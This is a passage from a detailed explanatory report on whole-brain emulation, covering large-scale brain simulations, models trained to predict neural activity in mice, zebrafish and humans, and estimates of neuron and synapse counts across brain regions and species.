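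Lu and colleagues compared their Digital Twin Brain with a person's brain activity. The simulated fMRI signal had a correlation above 0.98 with the real one in the regions that received input, and 0.75 across the cortex. But they had adjusted the model's parameters to match fMRI data from the same kind of task, so the correlations mostly measure how well the fitting worked. An fMRI signal also averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons, and many different circuits could produce the same average.

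The mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku, another Japanese supercomputer, models each cell in far more detail. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, who helped lead the project and co-wrote the 2025 survey, told GeekWire that each neuron has hundreds of compartments. According to the web page for Neulite, the simulator, the neurons are perisomatic models, which have active ion channels near the cell body and treat the dendrites as passive cables. The extra compartments therefore don't add local dendritic spikes.

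*One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (University of Electro-Communications, 2025) describes a model that covers 86 connected regions and draws on the Allen Institute's databases of cell types and connections. The connection data show which regions project to which others, but not which neuron contacts which, so the model's individual connections can't be copies of those in a real brain.

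Arkhipov also said that a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit in Fugaku's memory. But if the run time grew in proportion to the number of neurons, simulating one second of its activity would take about six hours.

Two human-scale efforts followed in 2026. Feng and colleagues report no slowdown for CerebroSim. At Germany's Jülich Research Centre, Markus Diesmann's team was preparing to simulate 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, about the size of the human cortex, on the JUPITER supercomputer. Diesmann says in *We're about to simulate a human brain on a supercomputer* that he wants such a large network because large ones "can do qualitatively different things than small ones".

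All of these runs show that computers can handle networks of this size, but not that anyone has copied a brain. None has the accurate connectome that Zanichelli and colleagues require for even a minimal emulation. The shuffling test that researchers used on fly models would make little sense here. Shuffling a fly model's connections removes structure that came from a real fly, but shuffling the connections between two blocks of CerebroSim would only produce another random draw from the same probabilities.

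### Seung's objection

In 2009 Markram promised a simulated human brain within ten years. Later that year Dharmendra Modha of IBM, by then a rival, announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's brain, with 1.6 billion neurons. Markram wrote to IBM's chief technology officer to call it a "scam", and sent copies to reporters.

Sebastian Seung, who later co-led the fly connectome project, thought Markram's own work was vulnerable to the same accusation. In a book excerpt published in Scientific American as *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, he argues that anyone can run a huge number of equations and say they resemble a brain. He thought Blue Brain's potentially fatal flaw was "the lack of a well-defined criterion for judging success". A Turing test, in which people try to tell the copy from the original, would help only once a simulation was nearly finished. Until then, its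 builders need another way to know whether they are getting closer.

Seung credited Markram with realistic model neurons, but his other main criticism was of the wiring. Blue Brain relied on Peters' rule, which holds that synapses form by chance wherever axons and dendrites touch. Researchers had already found exceptions, and Seung expected many more. He thought most of the information in a mammal's brain lies in the pattern of connections, because a human brain has far fewer types of neuron than neurons, and a modeller could reuse one model for each type. (The worm, by contrast, has about 100 types among its 300 neurons.) If he is right, a model with excellent neurons and random wiring leaves out most of what makes a brain work. He accepted that Blue Brain could add a real connectome later.

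The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac made a similar complaint in 2021, when he described Blue Brain's aim as a brain "realistically connected in the statistical sense". Markram's deadline passed in 2019 without a simulated human brain. By then he had launched the European Union's much larger Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023 and didn't produce one either.

Defenders of these projects mostly make more modest claims. Zanichelli and colleagues credit Blue Brain with methods for combining scattered data, which later mouse models built on. Blue Brain's researchers also released their software and a section of the model for others to use. Reviewers for the journal *eLife* welcomed that release and the direct comparisons between model and experiment in Isbister and colleagues' paper, but noted that only one figure dealt with simulations of the whole region. Arkhipov says the Fugaku run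 shows that such a simulation is technically feasible, but warns that a model can run on a supercomputer and still be incomplete or wrong. He says the Fugaku model lacks plasticity, neuromodulators and detailed sensory input, among other things.

They also expect practical uses. Researchers could trigger a seizure in a simulated cortex and watch it spread, or test a treatment without an animal. This is reasonable, but a model's results aren't much use unless it represents the relevant mechanism correctly. Feng and colleagues present epilepsy as a use for CerebroSim, and their evidence is two plots of 5,638 neurons firing in an epileptic and a normal version. They describe how the plots differ but don't compare either with recordings from patients.

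Smaller models have come closer to meeting Seung's demand. In 2020 a team at the Allen Institute modelled part of a mouse's visual cortex with about 52,000 detailed neurons, surrounded by 179,000 point neurons. The wiring was again statistical, but the team compared the model's responses to moving stripes with recordings from living mice. They then altered the circuit to see which versions fitted best, which led to predictions about how the visual cortex is wired. Independent experiments confirmed some of them. In a later study, the model's pattern of currents across the layers of the cortex didn't match recordings until researchers changed its connection strengths and added feedback from other areas. The team that built the K computer's cerebellum also tested its function, by having it reproduce a reflex that moves the eyes to follow a moving scene. Its main output cells fired at rates within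 the range seen in animals.

Seung's complaint still applies to the whole field. Zanichelli and colleagues list the lack of standard criteria for success among its main problems. One proposal is an "embodied Turing test", in which a simulated animal would have to explore, avoid threats and learn as well as a real one, but they describe it as more of a concept than a working benchmark. The test would also judge only behaviour, which can be misleading, as the worm connectome that learned to walk in a fly's body shows.

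## Copying a brain's function from recordings

Researchers can also try to copy what a brain does without copying its structure. They record the signals that enter a brain and the activity or behaviour that follows, then train an artificial neural network to reproduce the relationship between them. The network's internal connections needn't resemble the brain's, so by Sandberg and Bostrom's definition the result is a simulation rather than an emulation. This approach is attractive because it doesn't require researchers to trace axons or work out what each synapse does.

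Many of these projects borrow their method from large language models. They pool data from many recordings to train a foundation model, a large network that developers can adapt to particular tasks. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams are investing tens of millions of dollars in this approach, and that Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink all released or began building such models in 2026. Meta AI's *Introducing TRIBE v2* describes Meta's model, which predicts how human brains respond to complex stimuli.

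Researchers often call these models digital twins. Bai (2025), in *AI models of the brain could serve as 'digital twins' in research*, compares them to flight simulators because scientists could try out experiments on the model first. Ruohan Zhang uses the term more strictly in the University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain*, requiring a twin to represent one specific individual and keep receiving data from that person's living brain.

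### A model of the mouse visual cortex

The best-developed example is *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, 2025), which describes recordings of about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 mice. Each mouse watched videos with its head held still but could run on a treadmill. A microscope imaged calcium in its excitatory neurons six or seven times a second, while other instruments tracked its pupil and running speed.

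The network has four modules:

1. The perspective module works out what the mouse saw. It uses the pupil's position to estimate how the eye had turned, then traces rays of light between a model retina and the screen.
2. The modulation module converts running speed and pupil size into eight numbers that represent how active and alert the mouse was.
3. The core combines these inputs to calculate 512 visual features at each point in the image. It has some memory, so earlier frames can affect later predictions.
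4. The readout module gives each neuron a position in the image and a set of 512 weights. The neuron's predicted activity is r = exp(h · w + b), where h is the list of features at its position, w is its weights and b sets its baseline.

During training, a program compares each prediction r with the recorded activity y and adjusts all four modules to reduce the sum of r − y log r over all neurons and moments. Each term is smallest when r equals y.

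The team first trained the core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice, covering about 66,000 neurons. They then froze it and fitted only the other three modules to each new mouse. For comparison, they trained complete models from scratch on individual mice.

The researchers scored each model by correlating its predictions with a neuron's average response over repeated showings of the same stimulus. They divided the result by the highest correlation possible given the neuron's noise, so a perfect model would score 1. With the shared core, the median score on unseen natural videos passed 0.65 in every new mouse after less than 30 minutes of training data. Models trained from scratch needed more than an hour of data.

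The team also tested stimuli unlike anything in the training videos, including flashing dots, noise patterns and drifting patches of stripes. On the stripes, models with the shared core passed 0.55 after 16 minutes of natural video, while models trained from scratch again needed more than an hour. This is better evidence than the result on natural videos, which a model could achieve by exploiting patterns that only natural scenes contain.

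The models also reproduced the properties of single neurons. Many neurons in the visual cortex respond most to edges at a particular angle. Wang and colleagues measured this preferred angle in living mice and in the models. For the 11% of neurons with the sharpest preferences, the two measurements typically differed by only 4 degrees.

Models with these scores still leave a lot unexplained. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, so a score of 0.65 means the model captures about 42% of the variation a perfect model could predict. Averaging responses over repeated showings also removes activity that changes from one viewing to the next, which includes much of the activity the brain generates internally.

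The model's design also limits how closely it copies a brain. Its neurons are only outputs, so silencing one would not affect the others, though it could in a real cortex. The core combines the functions of the retina, thalamus and cortex without showing which of them does what. The model also needs a real mouse's running speed as an input, because it has no mechanism for starting a run. It can't learn from new visual input, because its parameters don't change after training.

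A functional copy is more useful for planning experiments. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* ran 10,000 fragments of natural images per neuron through a predictive model, far more than researchers could show a living mouse for every neuron of interest.

### Forecasting a zebrafish's brain activity

A copy that ran on its own would have to predict how a brain's activity continues, as well as how the brain responds to a video. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) is a public test of how well models predict continuing activity. It uses a two-hour recording of 71,721 neurons in the larval zebrafish whose wiring Harvard, Janelia and Google are mapping. During the recording, the fish saw nine kinds of visual display. It could move its tail, and in some displays the scene moved in response to its attempts to swim.

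The recording has one frame every 0.914 seconds. A model receives either 4 frames (under four seconds) or 256 frames (about four minutes) and must predict the next 32 (roughly half a minute). Its score is the average absolute difference between predicted and actual activity across all neurons. Two simple baselines serve as comparisons, one that repeats each neuron's recent average and one that gives each neuron's usual response to whatever the fish is seeing.

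Most models beat the baselines on average, and with four minutes of context they remained useful through the whole half minute they had to predict. With only four frames of context they did much worse, and at the last step only 53 of 120 test results beat the baseline that used the fish's average responses.

Models that combined information across neurons also did no better overall than those that forecast each neuron from its own past, with one exception. *Forecasting Whole-Brain Neuronal Activity from Volumetric Video* (Immer, Lueckmann and colleagues, 2025) describes that exception, a model that works directly on the three-dimensional video. It did best with four frames of context, especially for the next frame. Neurons in a brain constantly affect one another, so a forecast that ignores this can't have captured how the brain works, however well it scores.

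Immer and colleagues also found that training the video model first on recordings from other fish didn't help, even with about ten times as much data. Data from other animals helped the mouse model a great deal, but the tasks differ. Mice may process the same video in similar ways, while a fish's continuing activity may depend more on its own recent history.

The video model predicts each future frame directly. Immer and colleagues found this more accurate than predicting one frame at a time and feeding each prediction back in. But a running copy of a brain would have to use the less accurate step-by-step method, because its next state depends on its last one and on whatever has just happened in the world.

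Nobody knows how accurate the best possible forecast could be, because synapses release neurotransmitter partly at random and the recording leaves out neuromodulators and what the fish smelled or heard. Forecast errors tended to be larger in the pallium, a region that Lueckmann and colleagues connect with learning and memory.

### Stanford's model of the human brain

On 2 November 2026, Stanford's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute announced a project to build a digital twin of the human brain. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, or around 140 hours per person. Private donors are funding the project, but Stanford has not disclosed the amount. Chan (2026) reported in *University launches project to develop predictive models of the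 brain* that, as of 11 November, the team was still waiting for ethics approval to recruit participants.

The project will scan participants with two kinds of scanner, one after the other. A powerful MRI machine will track blood flow and oxygen to within about a millimetre, but too slowly to show when neurons fire. A wearable helmet will detect the magnetic fields from neurons' electrical currents with millisecond accuracy, but it is poor at locating their source. In the first of ten planned rounds, participants will watch and listen to natural scenes, make memory judgements and describe what they experienced.

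The plan depends on what the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) calls the super-resolution hypothesis. The team expects that a model that has to match both kinds of scan and the person's behaviour will reveal brain activity in finer detail than either scanner can, "rivaling what would be possible with invasive recordings".

The Transmitter reports that questions remain about the project's usefulness and feasibility, and an obvious one is whether its hypothesis is correct. As with the Digital Twin Brain's fMRI data, many different firing patterns could produce the same scans. Each further constraint rules some of them out, but the constraints may not leave only the real one. The team will test the model on conditions it wasn't trained on and on other groups' data. New scans can't confirm detail that scanners don't show, so the hypothesis needs to be tested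 against recordings from electrodes inside the brain.

The project also aims to predict what happens when doctors intervene in a brain. Daniel Yamins, one of its researchers, gives the example of moving a brain from a diseased state to a healthy one and asks, "Where do you perturb so that will happen?" The first round of data will come from people watching, listening and answering, so it will be of limited use for predicting the effects of an intervention.

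In November 2026 Bing Wen Brunton, whose group put a worm's connectome in a fly's body, and Patrick Mineault debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain it. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* raises the possibility that these models have too many parameters to yield simple principles. For someone who only wants a working copy, that matters less than the essay's other concern, which is that most results so far cover one brain region or a few similar tasks. A copy has to handle everything the original brain does.

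Brunton and Mineault also debated whether a model of the brain needs a model of the body. The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* argues that it does, since a brain senses and acts only through its body, and an animal's movements determine what it senses next. People in scanners can't move much, so recordings of them capture little of this interaction between movement and sensation.

### What a diary leaves out

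A language model trained on a diary, the survey's example, shows how functional copying can fail because of what Zanichelli and colleagues call an information bottleneck. Someone who wrote 500 words a day for 50 years would produce about 9 million words, or about 55 megabytes of text. Storing a human brain's synapses takes 1.2 petabytes, about 20 million times as much.

But a model could learn what people have in common from other people, much as the mouse model's core did from other mice, and use the diary only for what is particular to the writer. It still couldn't recover a memory that the diary never mentions, because nobody else has it. The bottleneck is therefore a more serious problem for copying a person than for building a generic intelligence.

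Recordings of neurons carry much more information than a diary, but even a complete recording can leave the system undetermined. Suppose two neurons, B and C, always fire together at the same rate x, and both drive a third neuron whose activity is

y = v₁B + v₂C

If y always equals 5x, then v₁ + v₂ = 5. The strengths could be 5 and 0, or 1 and 4, and we couldn't tell which from recordings of all three neurons, however long they ran. A model with the wrong pair would make perfect predictions until an injury, a drug, new learning or something else made B and C behave differently. An experimenter who activates B alone can measure v₁ immediately.

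### Training a digital animal

The most ambitious version of functional copying would start from behaviour. A commenter on Steven Byrnes's *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* describes a plan from a workshop group called "Lo-Fi Uploading". Engineers would record real mice in a laboratory full of cameras and sensors, some of them on the mice. They would build a simulation of the laboratory and of a mouse's body, then train a neural network to control that body until it behaves like the real animal. Next they would train a second network to predict the first one's settings from a brain scan. Finally they would merge the two networks, so that the combined model could use whatever data exist about an individual.

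The second network is meant to avoid the bottleneck. A scan might contain memories that an animal's behaviour never revealed, and the builders wouldn't need to know how the brain stores them. The commenter says the plan doesn't strictly require neuroscience, though it would help in choosing the network's design.

A neural network's units can be rearranged without changing its behaviour. Two networks trained separately on the same mouse could therefore have completely different settings, and nobody could predict both from a scan. The models would need a common framework, like the core that the mouse models share.

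Some evidence suggests that a scan could predict part of what a neuron does. Wang and colleagues also modelled the MICrONS mouse, whose visual cortex had been both recorded and mapped. They could identify which of 11 cell types a neuron belonged to 32% of the time from its 512 readout weights alone, compared with 9% by chance. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* reports that neurons with similar responses to videos also tend to connect to each other. Structure and function are therefore loosely related, but the plan requires the harder inference, from a scan to a complete set of working parameters.

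Another commenter doubts that anyone could verify such a copy, because it might miss something subtle that its builders never thought to check. The missing memories would be especially hard to check, since the builders would have no record to compare them with. They could, however, teach an animal something, leave that training out of the behavioural data, and test whether a copy made with the animal's scan remembers it.

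### Data that would narrow the gap

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that passive recordings often can't determine a model's parameters, and they call for data from targeted interventions. For the mouse model, this would mean activating or silencing chosen neurons with light while recording the rest, then testing whether the model predicts the effects of interventions left out of its training data. The present model would fail this test because its neurons don't affect one another. A successor would have to include those interactions, which would bring it closer to an emulation.

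Wiring from the same animal would also help by ruling out connections that don't exist. Once the zebrafish's connectome is finished, researchers can run the first test of this across a whole vertebrate brain by checking whether models that use the wiring predict the fish's activity better than models that don't. They can't stimulate that fish's neurons now, however, so a dataset that combined recordings, stimulation and wiring would need a new animal.

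## How the human brain divides between cortex and other tissue

Every way of copying a brain gets easier if there is less brain to copy. A builder who thinks intelligence depends mainly on the neocortex might copy only that, but the saving looks very different in grams, neurons and synapses. The most widely cited figures come from Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues (2009), in *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells make the human brain*, who weighed the parts of four men's brains and estimated how many neurons each part had:

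| Part | Mass | Share of mass | Neurons | Share of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebral cortex, with its white matter | 1,233 g | 82% | 16.3 billion | 19% |
| Cerebellum | 154 g | 10% | 69.0 billion | 80% |
| Rest of brain | 118 g | 8% | 0.69 billion | Under 1% |

"Rest of brain" here means the basal ganglia, thalamus, hypothalamus, midbrain and pons. The team left out the medulla because the autopsies had cut through it at different heights.

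Each gram of cerebellum contains about 450 million neurons, compared with 13 million for the cortex and 6 million for the rest of the brain. Most of the cerebellum's neurons are granule cells, which are tiny. The cortex's figure is low partly because it includes the white matter, the mass of axons beneath the surface, which contains few cell bodies.

### Counting neurons by dissolving the tissue

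For decades, textbooks put the number of neurons in the human brain at 100 billion. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) reports that in an informal 2007 survey of senior neuroscientists, most accepted that number but none could cite an original source for it.

The usual way to count cells is stereology. Researchers count the cells in small sample volumes within thin slices, then scale up to the whole structure. This works well when cells are spread fairly evenly, but a whole brain is large and its density varies enormously from place to place. The isotropic fractionator, which Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent introduced in 2005, gets round the problem by turning the tissue into a uniform liquid:

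1. Technicians fix the brain, separate its main parts and cut each part into small pieces.
2. They grind the pieces in a detergent solution, which breaks open the cells but leaves their nuclei intact.
3. They shake the liquid until the nuclei are evenly distributed, and measure its volume.
4. They add a dye that makes DNA glow and count the nuclei in a tiny, known volume under a microscope. Multiplying that density by the total volume gives the number of cells.
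5. They add an antibody that attaches to NeuN, a protein found in the nuclei of most neurons. They check at least 500 nuclei and calculate what fraction are neurons.

Azevedo and colleagues estimated that the cerebral cortex contains 77.2 billion nuclei, of which about 21% belong to neurons, giving 16.3 billion neurons. Processing one brain typically took four to six weeks.

The antibody doesn't label Purkinje cells, the large cells that carry the output of the cerebellar cortex, or certain neurons in the brainstem. Missing the Purkinje cells hardly affects the count because there are only about 28 million of them. The neuron count for the rest of brain is less certain, but that region has only 8.4 billion cells of all kinds. Even if all of them were neurons, which is impossible, they would make up only 9% of the brain's neurons.

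Researchers who use stereology have also checked the 2009 count. In *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* (2014), Walløe, Pakkenberg and Fabricius found that the count outside the cerebellum fell within the normal range. They consider the fractionator reliable for total cell numbers if the stain identifies the cells correctly. *The search for true numbers of neurons and glial cells* (2016), a review of 150 years of cell counting, likewise describes the method as validated.

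### The dispute over 86 billion

The four brains had an average of 86 billion neurons, and that number soon replaced 100 billion. In *Eighty-six billion and counting* (2024), Goriely, a mathematician at Oxford, accepts the method for the sake of argument but argues that data from four people can't support such a precise conclusion.

The 2009 paper gave the average, the standard deviation and the range, which is enough to work out all four counts: 78.8, 79.7, 90.3 and 95.4 billion. To estimate the average for men in general, Goriely calculated a 95% confidence interval:

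86.1 ± 3.18 × 8.1/√4 ≈ 86 ± 13 billion

Here 8.1 is the standard deviation, 4 is the number of brains, and 3.18 is the multiplier for a sample this small. The true average could therefore be from about 73 to 99 billion.

He found only one other study that had counted the neurons in whole human brains. In *Cell number changes in Alzheimer's disease relate to dementia* (2013), Andrade-Moraes, Oliveira-Pinto and colleagues used the same method on the brains of women with and without Alzheimer's disease. The five women without cognitive impairment died between the ages of 71 and 84 and had 62 to 72 billion neurons, averaging 67 billion. The highest of these counts was lower than the lowest count among the four men.

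Part of the gap may come from size, since the men's brains weighed 1,509 grams on average and the women's 1,291. Scaling the women's average up in proportion gives 79 billion neurons. But heavier brains didn't have more neurons among the five women. The lightest, at 1,014 grams, had 72 billion, and the heaviest, at 1,403 grams, had 63 billion. Goriely doubts that age explains the gap, because the cortex seems to lose very few neurons in normal ageing. He also suggests that the two teams may have made different systematic errors, for instance in where they cut.

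Lent, who worked on both studies, defended the number in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025). He stressed how hard it is to study human brains after death, but also recommended using such estimates with caution. Christopher von Bartheld, who worked on the 2016 review, also replied. According to Darwinian Conservatism's *86 Billion Neurons in the Human Brain Explain Our Human Nature* (2026), he agreed that it would be absurd to think every brain has exactly 86 billion neurons, and attributed the spread to biological variation.

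Goriely seems right about the precision. The samples are small because the work is difficult, but that doesn't make the average more certain. "Between 60 and 100 billion" would be a fairer summary of the evidence.

For someone deciding what to copy, the split between parts matters more than the total, but counts of cortical neurons also disagree. *The uniqueness of the human brain* (Pittella, 2024) lists four studies of the cortex whose averages range from 10.2 to 21 billion neurons. The lowest average comes from *The influence of age and sex on the absolute cell numbers* (Castro-Fonseca, Morais and da Silva, 2023), which applied the fractionator to 43 brains. The highest count among those brains was 14.4 billion, below the 2009 average of 16.3 billion from the same method. Chance is unlikely to explain this difference, so the teams may have cut or processed the cortex differently.

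The cerebellum's neuron count is also uncertain. Walløe and colleagues report a stereological estimate of 109 billion granule cells, while the fractionator estimate is 69 billion neurons of all types.

Even so, the cerebellum has far more neurons than the cortex in every combination of estimates. Its share of the brain's neurons is smallest, at 74%, when the fractionator estimate of 69 billion is combined with the highest average for the cortex, 23 billion for men's neocortex. Its share is largest, at 91%, with 109 billion neurons in the cerebellum and 10.2 billion in the cortex.

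### What counts as cortex

Estimates of how much of the brain is cortex differ mainly because of the white matter. Azevedo and colleagues included it to reach 82%. When they shaved the grey matter off the surface and weighed it separately, it made up only 42% of the brain. Other sources give somewhat different values for both measures:

| What counts as cortex | Share of the brain |
|---|---|
| Cerebral cortex with white matter | 75.5 to 84% |
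| Cortical grey matter alone | 42 to 50% |
| Neocortical grey matter alone | 35 to 37% |

The range in the top row comes from *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), which quotes three earlier measurements. The 50% figure is a share of volume from *Evolution of the human brain*. The bottom row is a rough calculation from the work that Walløe and colleagues describe. The four lobes total 514 cubic centimetres of neocortex in men and 437 in women, from brains weighing about 1,400 and 1,250 grams. A cubic centimetre of brain weighs roughly a gram. The true shares may be a little higher, because tissue can shrink when prepared for the microscope.

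Cortex makes up about four-fifths of the human brain if white matter is included, while neocortex makes up little more than a third if it is excluded. Anyone comparing such figures needs to know whether each includes white matter.

Whether the hippocampus and amygdala are counted as cortex or as other tissue makes much less difference. Azevedo and colleagues separated the cortex by cutting through the white matter along the surface of the striatum, which left the hippocampus with the cortex. They don't name the amygdala in their list of the remaining regions. Oliveira-Pinto, Andrade-Moraes and colleagues, in *Do age and sex impact on the absolute cell numbers*, counted 1.5 to 1.9 billion cells of all kinds in the medial temporal lobe, which contains both structures and the neighbouring cortex. The cerebral cortex has 77 billion such cells, so moving the whole region would change the cortex's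 total by about 2%, or at most 5% if the count covers only one side of the brain.

These studies count the striatum as part of the "rest of brain", as *All brains are made of this* states. Someone building an emulation might well want to include it with the cortex, since the two work closely together. Doing so would not change the totals much, because the entire rest of brain weighs only 118 grams and has 0.69 billion neurons.

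The number of neurons in the neocortex varies widely between people. Among 94 Danish brains that Pakkenberg and Gundersen examined in 1997, it ranged from 14.7 to 32 billion. The difference between those extremes is about 25 times the number of neurons in all of the brain outside the cortex and cerebellum.

Some structures outside the cortex are very small. *Early neurone loss in Alzheimer's disease* reports average neuron counts from 19 elderly people without the disease. The locus coeruleus, a brainstem cluster that supplies the neuromodulator noradrenaline to much of the brain, had about 17,500 neurons. The nucleus basalis, which supplies acetylcholine to the cortex, had about 169,000. Including either would not noticeably increase the size of an emulation, though it might affect what the emulation could do.

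### What a copy of the cortex alone would save

With the 2009 figures, a builder's options look like this:

| What the copy includes | Tissue to image | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 1,505 g | 86.1 billion |
| Everything except the rest of brain | 1,387 g (92%) | 85.4 billion (99%) |
| Everything except the cerebellum | 1,351 g (90%) | 17.0 billion (20%) |
| Cerebral cortex with white matter | 1,233 g (82%) | 16.3 billion (19%) |

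Copying only the cortex would cut imaging time by less than a fifth, because imaging time depends on the volume of tissue. A four-year project would still need around 39,000 electron microscopes instead of 48,000, costing at least $20 billion instead of $24 billion.

Skipping the white matter would save far more, because grey matter is only 42% of the brain. But white matter contains the long axons that connect regions of cortex, so a map without it would show thousands of local circuits and almost nothing about how distant ones connect. *Aging and the human neocortex* estimates that a young adult has 150,000 to 180,000 kilometres of insulated nerve fibre.

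The proofreading saved by copying only the cortex is harder to estimate. If every neuron cost the same to proofread, the cost would fall by 81%. If every cubic micron of tissue took the same time to proofread, the cost would fall by only 18%. Schons uses this measure, speed by volume, for PATHFINDER. The real saving is probably well below 81%, because the neocortex's pyramidal cells take so long to proofread.

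Leaving out the cerebellum would also shrink the copy by less if the copy had to include glia. The cerebellum has only about one non-neuronal cell for every four neurons, while the cortex, with its white matter, has nearly four per neuron. The omission would remove 80% of the brain's neurons but only half of its cells.

A copy without the "rest of brain" would easily meet the survey's original threshold for a "whole brain" model, since it would have 99% of the neurons. It would narrowly miss the later threshold because it would have only about 92% of the tissue.

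### Counting synapses instead

Neuron counts are a poor guide to how large a computer an emulation would need, because cerebellar and cortical neurons have such different numbers of connections. A cerebellar granule cell typically receives only a few inputs, while a neocortical neuron receives thousands. *Aging and the human neocortex* estimates that the neocortex has about 150 trillion synapses.

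The human-scale model of the cerebellum on the K computer has 5.4 trillion synapses, or about 80 per neuron. If the real cerebellum is similar, it has roughly 3 to 4% of the synapses in the cortex and cerebellum combined. Leaving it out of an emulation would then remove four-fifths of the brain's neurons but only a small share of its synapses.

The model's builders chose that figure rather than counting it in tissue, and it may be too low. Granule cells pass their signals to Purkinje cells, which have far more inputs than granule cells do. *Non-allometric expansion and enhanced compartmentalization of Purkinje cell dendrites* found that human Purkinje cells are substantially larger than previously described, with 6 to 7 centimetres of dendrite each, making them the largest neurons in the brain. But even if the cerebellum had ten times as many synapses as in the model, its share of the brain's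 synapses would be only about a quarter.

A simulation of the cortex alone would need nearly as large a machine as a simulation of the whole brain. At 12 bytes per synapse, the connections of the neocortex would take 1.8 petabytes, while those of the cerebellum would take 0.065 petabytes if the K computer model is about right. The survey's 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron would give the cerebral cortex only 0.25 to 0.5 petabytes, about a fifth of the total for a whole brain. That estimate is too low because the survey's figures are averages over all the brain's neurons, and those in the cortex have many more synapses than average.

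Adding the rest of brain to a copy of the cortex would add little work by most of these measures. It would mean imaging about 10% more tissue and modelling about 4% more neurons. If each added neuron had 10,000 synapses, a generous allowance, the number of synapses would rise by about 5%. A builder who isn't sure whether the cortex can work without this tissue would therefore save little work by leaving it out, unless its cells turn out to be unusually hard to model.

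## How the division differs between species

The proportion of the brain that is cortex varies widely between species, so comparing them gives a rough test of what intelligence depends on. Elephants and many whales have a heavier cortex than humans. Birds have no neocortex, yet some make tools.

### The neocortex's share of the brain

The most widely used volumes come from the anatomist Heinz Stephan and his colleagues, who measured the parts of the brain in many insectivores and primates. According to the biological measurements database BioNumbers, their 1982 figures for the neocortex range from 14% of brain volume in basal insectivores, such as hedgehogs, to 80% in humans. The human figure evidently includes white matter. It is also approximate, because *In the Light of Evolution* quotes 75.7% from the same study.

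Other mammals fall between these extremes. *Coordinated scaling of cortical and cerebellar numbers of neurons* (Herculano-Houzel, 2010) puts the cerebral cortex's share of brain mass at 84% for humans, 76% for macaques, 66% for marmosets, 43% for tree shrews and only 28% for the least shrew. These figures cover the whole cortex, including older parts such as the hippocampus, which are relatively large in small mammals. This helps to explain why the shrew's figure is so far above 14%.

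The cortex makes up a slightly larger share of the brain in humans than in horses (74.5%) or chimpanzees (73%). Mahon (2024), in *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, gives figures of about 72% for toothed whales and 79% for the grivet, an African monkey.

The neocortex's share of the brain has also grown over time. *Digitized endocasts and brains* estimates this share from casts of the inside of fossil skulls, using surface area because a cast shows nothing beneath the surface. Across 155 specimens from extinct and living animals, the neocortex covered about 15% of the brain's surface 60 million years ago and covers an average of 58% today.

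### Mass without a matching share of neurons

The cortex's share of the brain's neurons has not grown along with its share of mass. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Not All Brains Are Made the Same*, compared 28 species and found that the cortex typically has about 20% of the brain's neurons, however large the brain is, while the cerebellum has 70 to 80%. Many neuroscientists took the increase in the cortex's share of mass to mean that brain evolution was mainly a matter of adding cortex, but the neuron counts don't support that interpretation.

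The table shows shares for five species, all calculated from counts made by dissolving the tissue and counting the nuclei. The elephant shrew and hyrax figures come from Neves, Ferreira and colleagues (2014), in *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of afrotherians*, and the pig and giraffe figures from Kazu, Maldonado and colleagues (2014), in *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla*. The human figures come from Azevedo and colleagues.

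| Animal | Brain | Cortex, share of mass | Cortex, share of neurons | Cerebellum, share of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elephant shrew | 1 g | 45% | 20% | 69% |
| Rock hyrax | 17 g | 62% | 26% | 65% |
| Pig | 58 g | 62% | 13% | 84% |
| Giraffe | 528 g | 74% | 16% | 83% |
| Human | 1,505 g | 82% | 19% | 80% |

An elephant shrew (a mouse-sized African mammal) has about the same share of its neurons in the cortex as a human does. The cortex makes up the same share of brain mass in the hyrax and the pig, but it holds twice as large a share of the brain's neurons in the hyrax.

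The cortex gains mass faster than the cerebellum because its neurons get bigger. In a large brain, long axons have to link distant parts of the cortex through the white matter, so this white matter expands quickly. The cerebellum's white matter mostly carries signals into and out of the cerebellum, and expands less.

Across 19 species, Herculano-Houzel found an average of 3.6 neurons in the cerebellum for each one in the cortex, with a standard deviation of 1.6. A straight line fitted to the same species gives 4.2, the figure she usually quotes. The average is a better guide to mammals in general, because human counts are so much larger than the others that they largely determine the line, and the human ratio is 4.2.

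The ratio of cortical neurons to other neurons varies widely between species when the cerebellum is left out. Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas (2014), in *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, compared the cortex with the rest of the brain, excluding the cerebellum, in 41 species. Rodents, shrews and several other groups have about 2 cortical neurons for each neuron in the rest of the brain. Pigs, antelopes and giraffes average 7, and primates nearly 14. Humans have 24, though the bonnet macaque has 27. In primates, the cortex gained neurons relative to the subcortical tissue, but so did the cerebellum, so the cortex's share of all brain neurons stayed roughly the same.

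A copy of a human cortex would leave out one subcortical neuron for every 24 neurons it included, while a copy of a typical rodent's cortex would leave out one for every two. This makes a mouse a poor stand-in for a human when testing whether a cortex can work alone.

### The scaling rule for cortex

A scaling rule relates the mass of a structure, M, to its number of neurons, N:

M = a × Nᵇ

If b is 1, doubling the neurons doubles the mass. If b is higher, the mass grows faster than the number of neurons. For the cerebral cortex, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found that b is 1.09 in primates and 1.69 in the other mammals they studied. Giving each kind of cortex ten times as many neurons has very different results:

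| | Primates | Other mammals |
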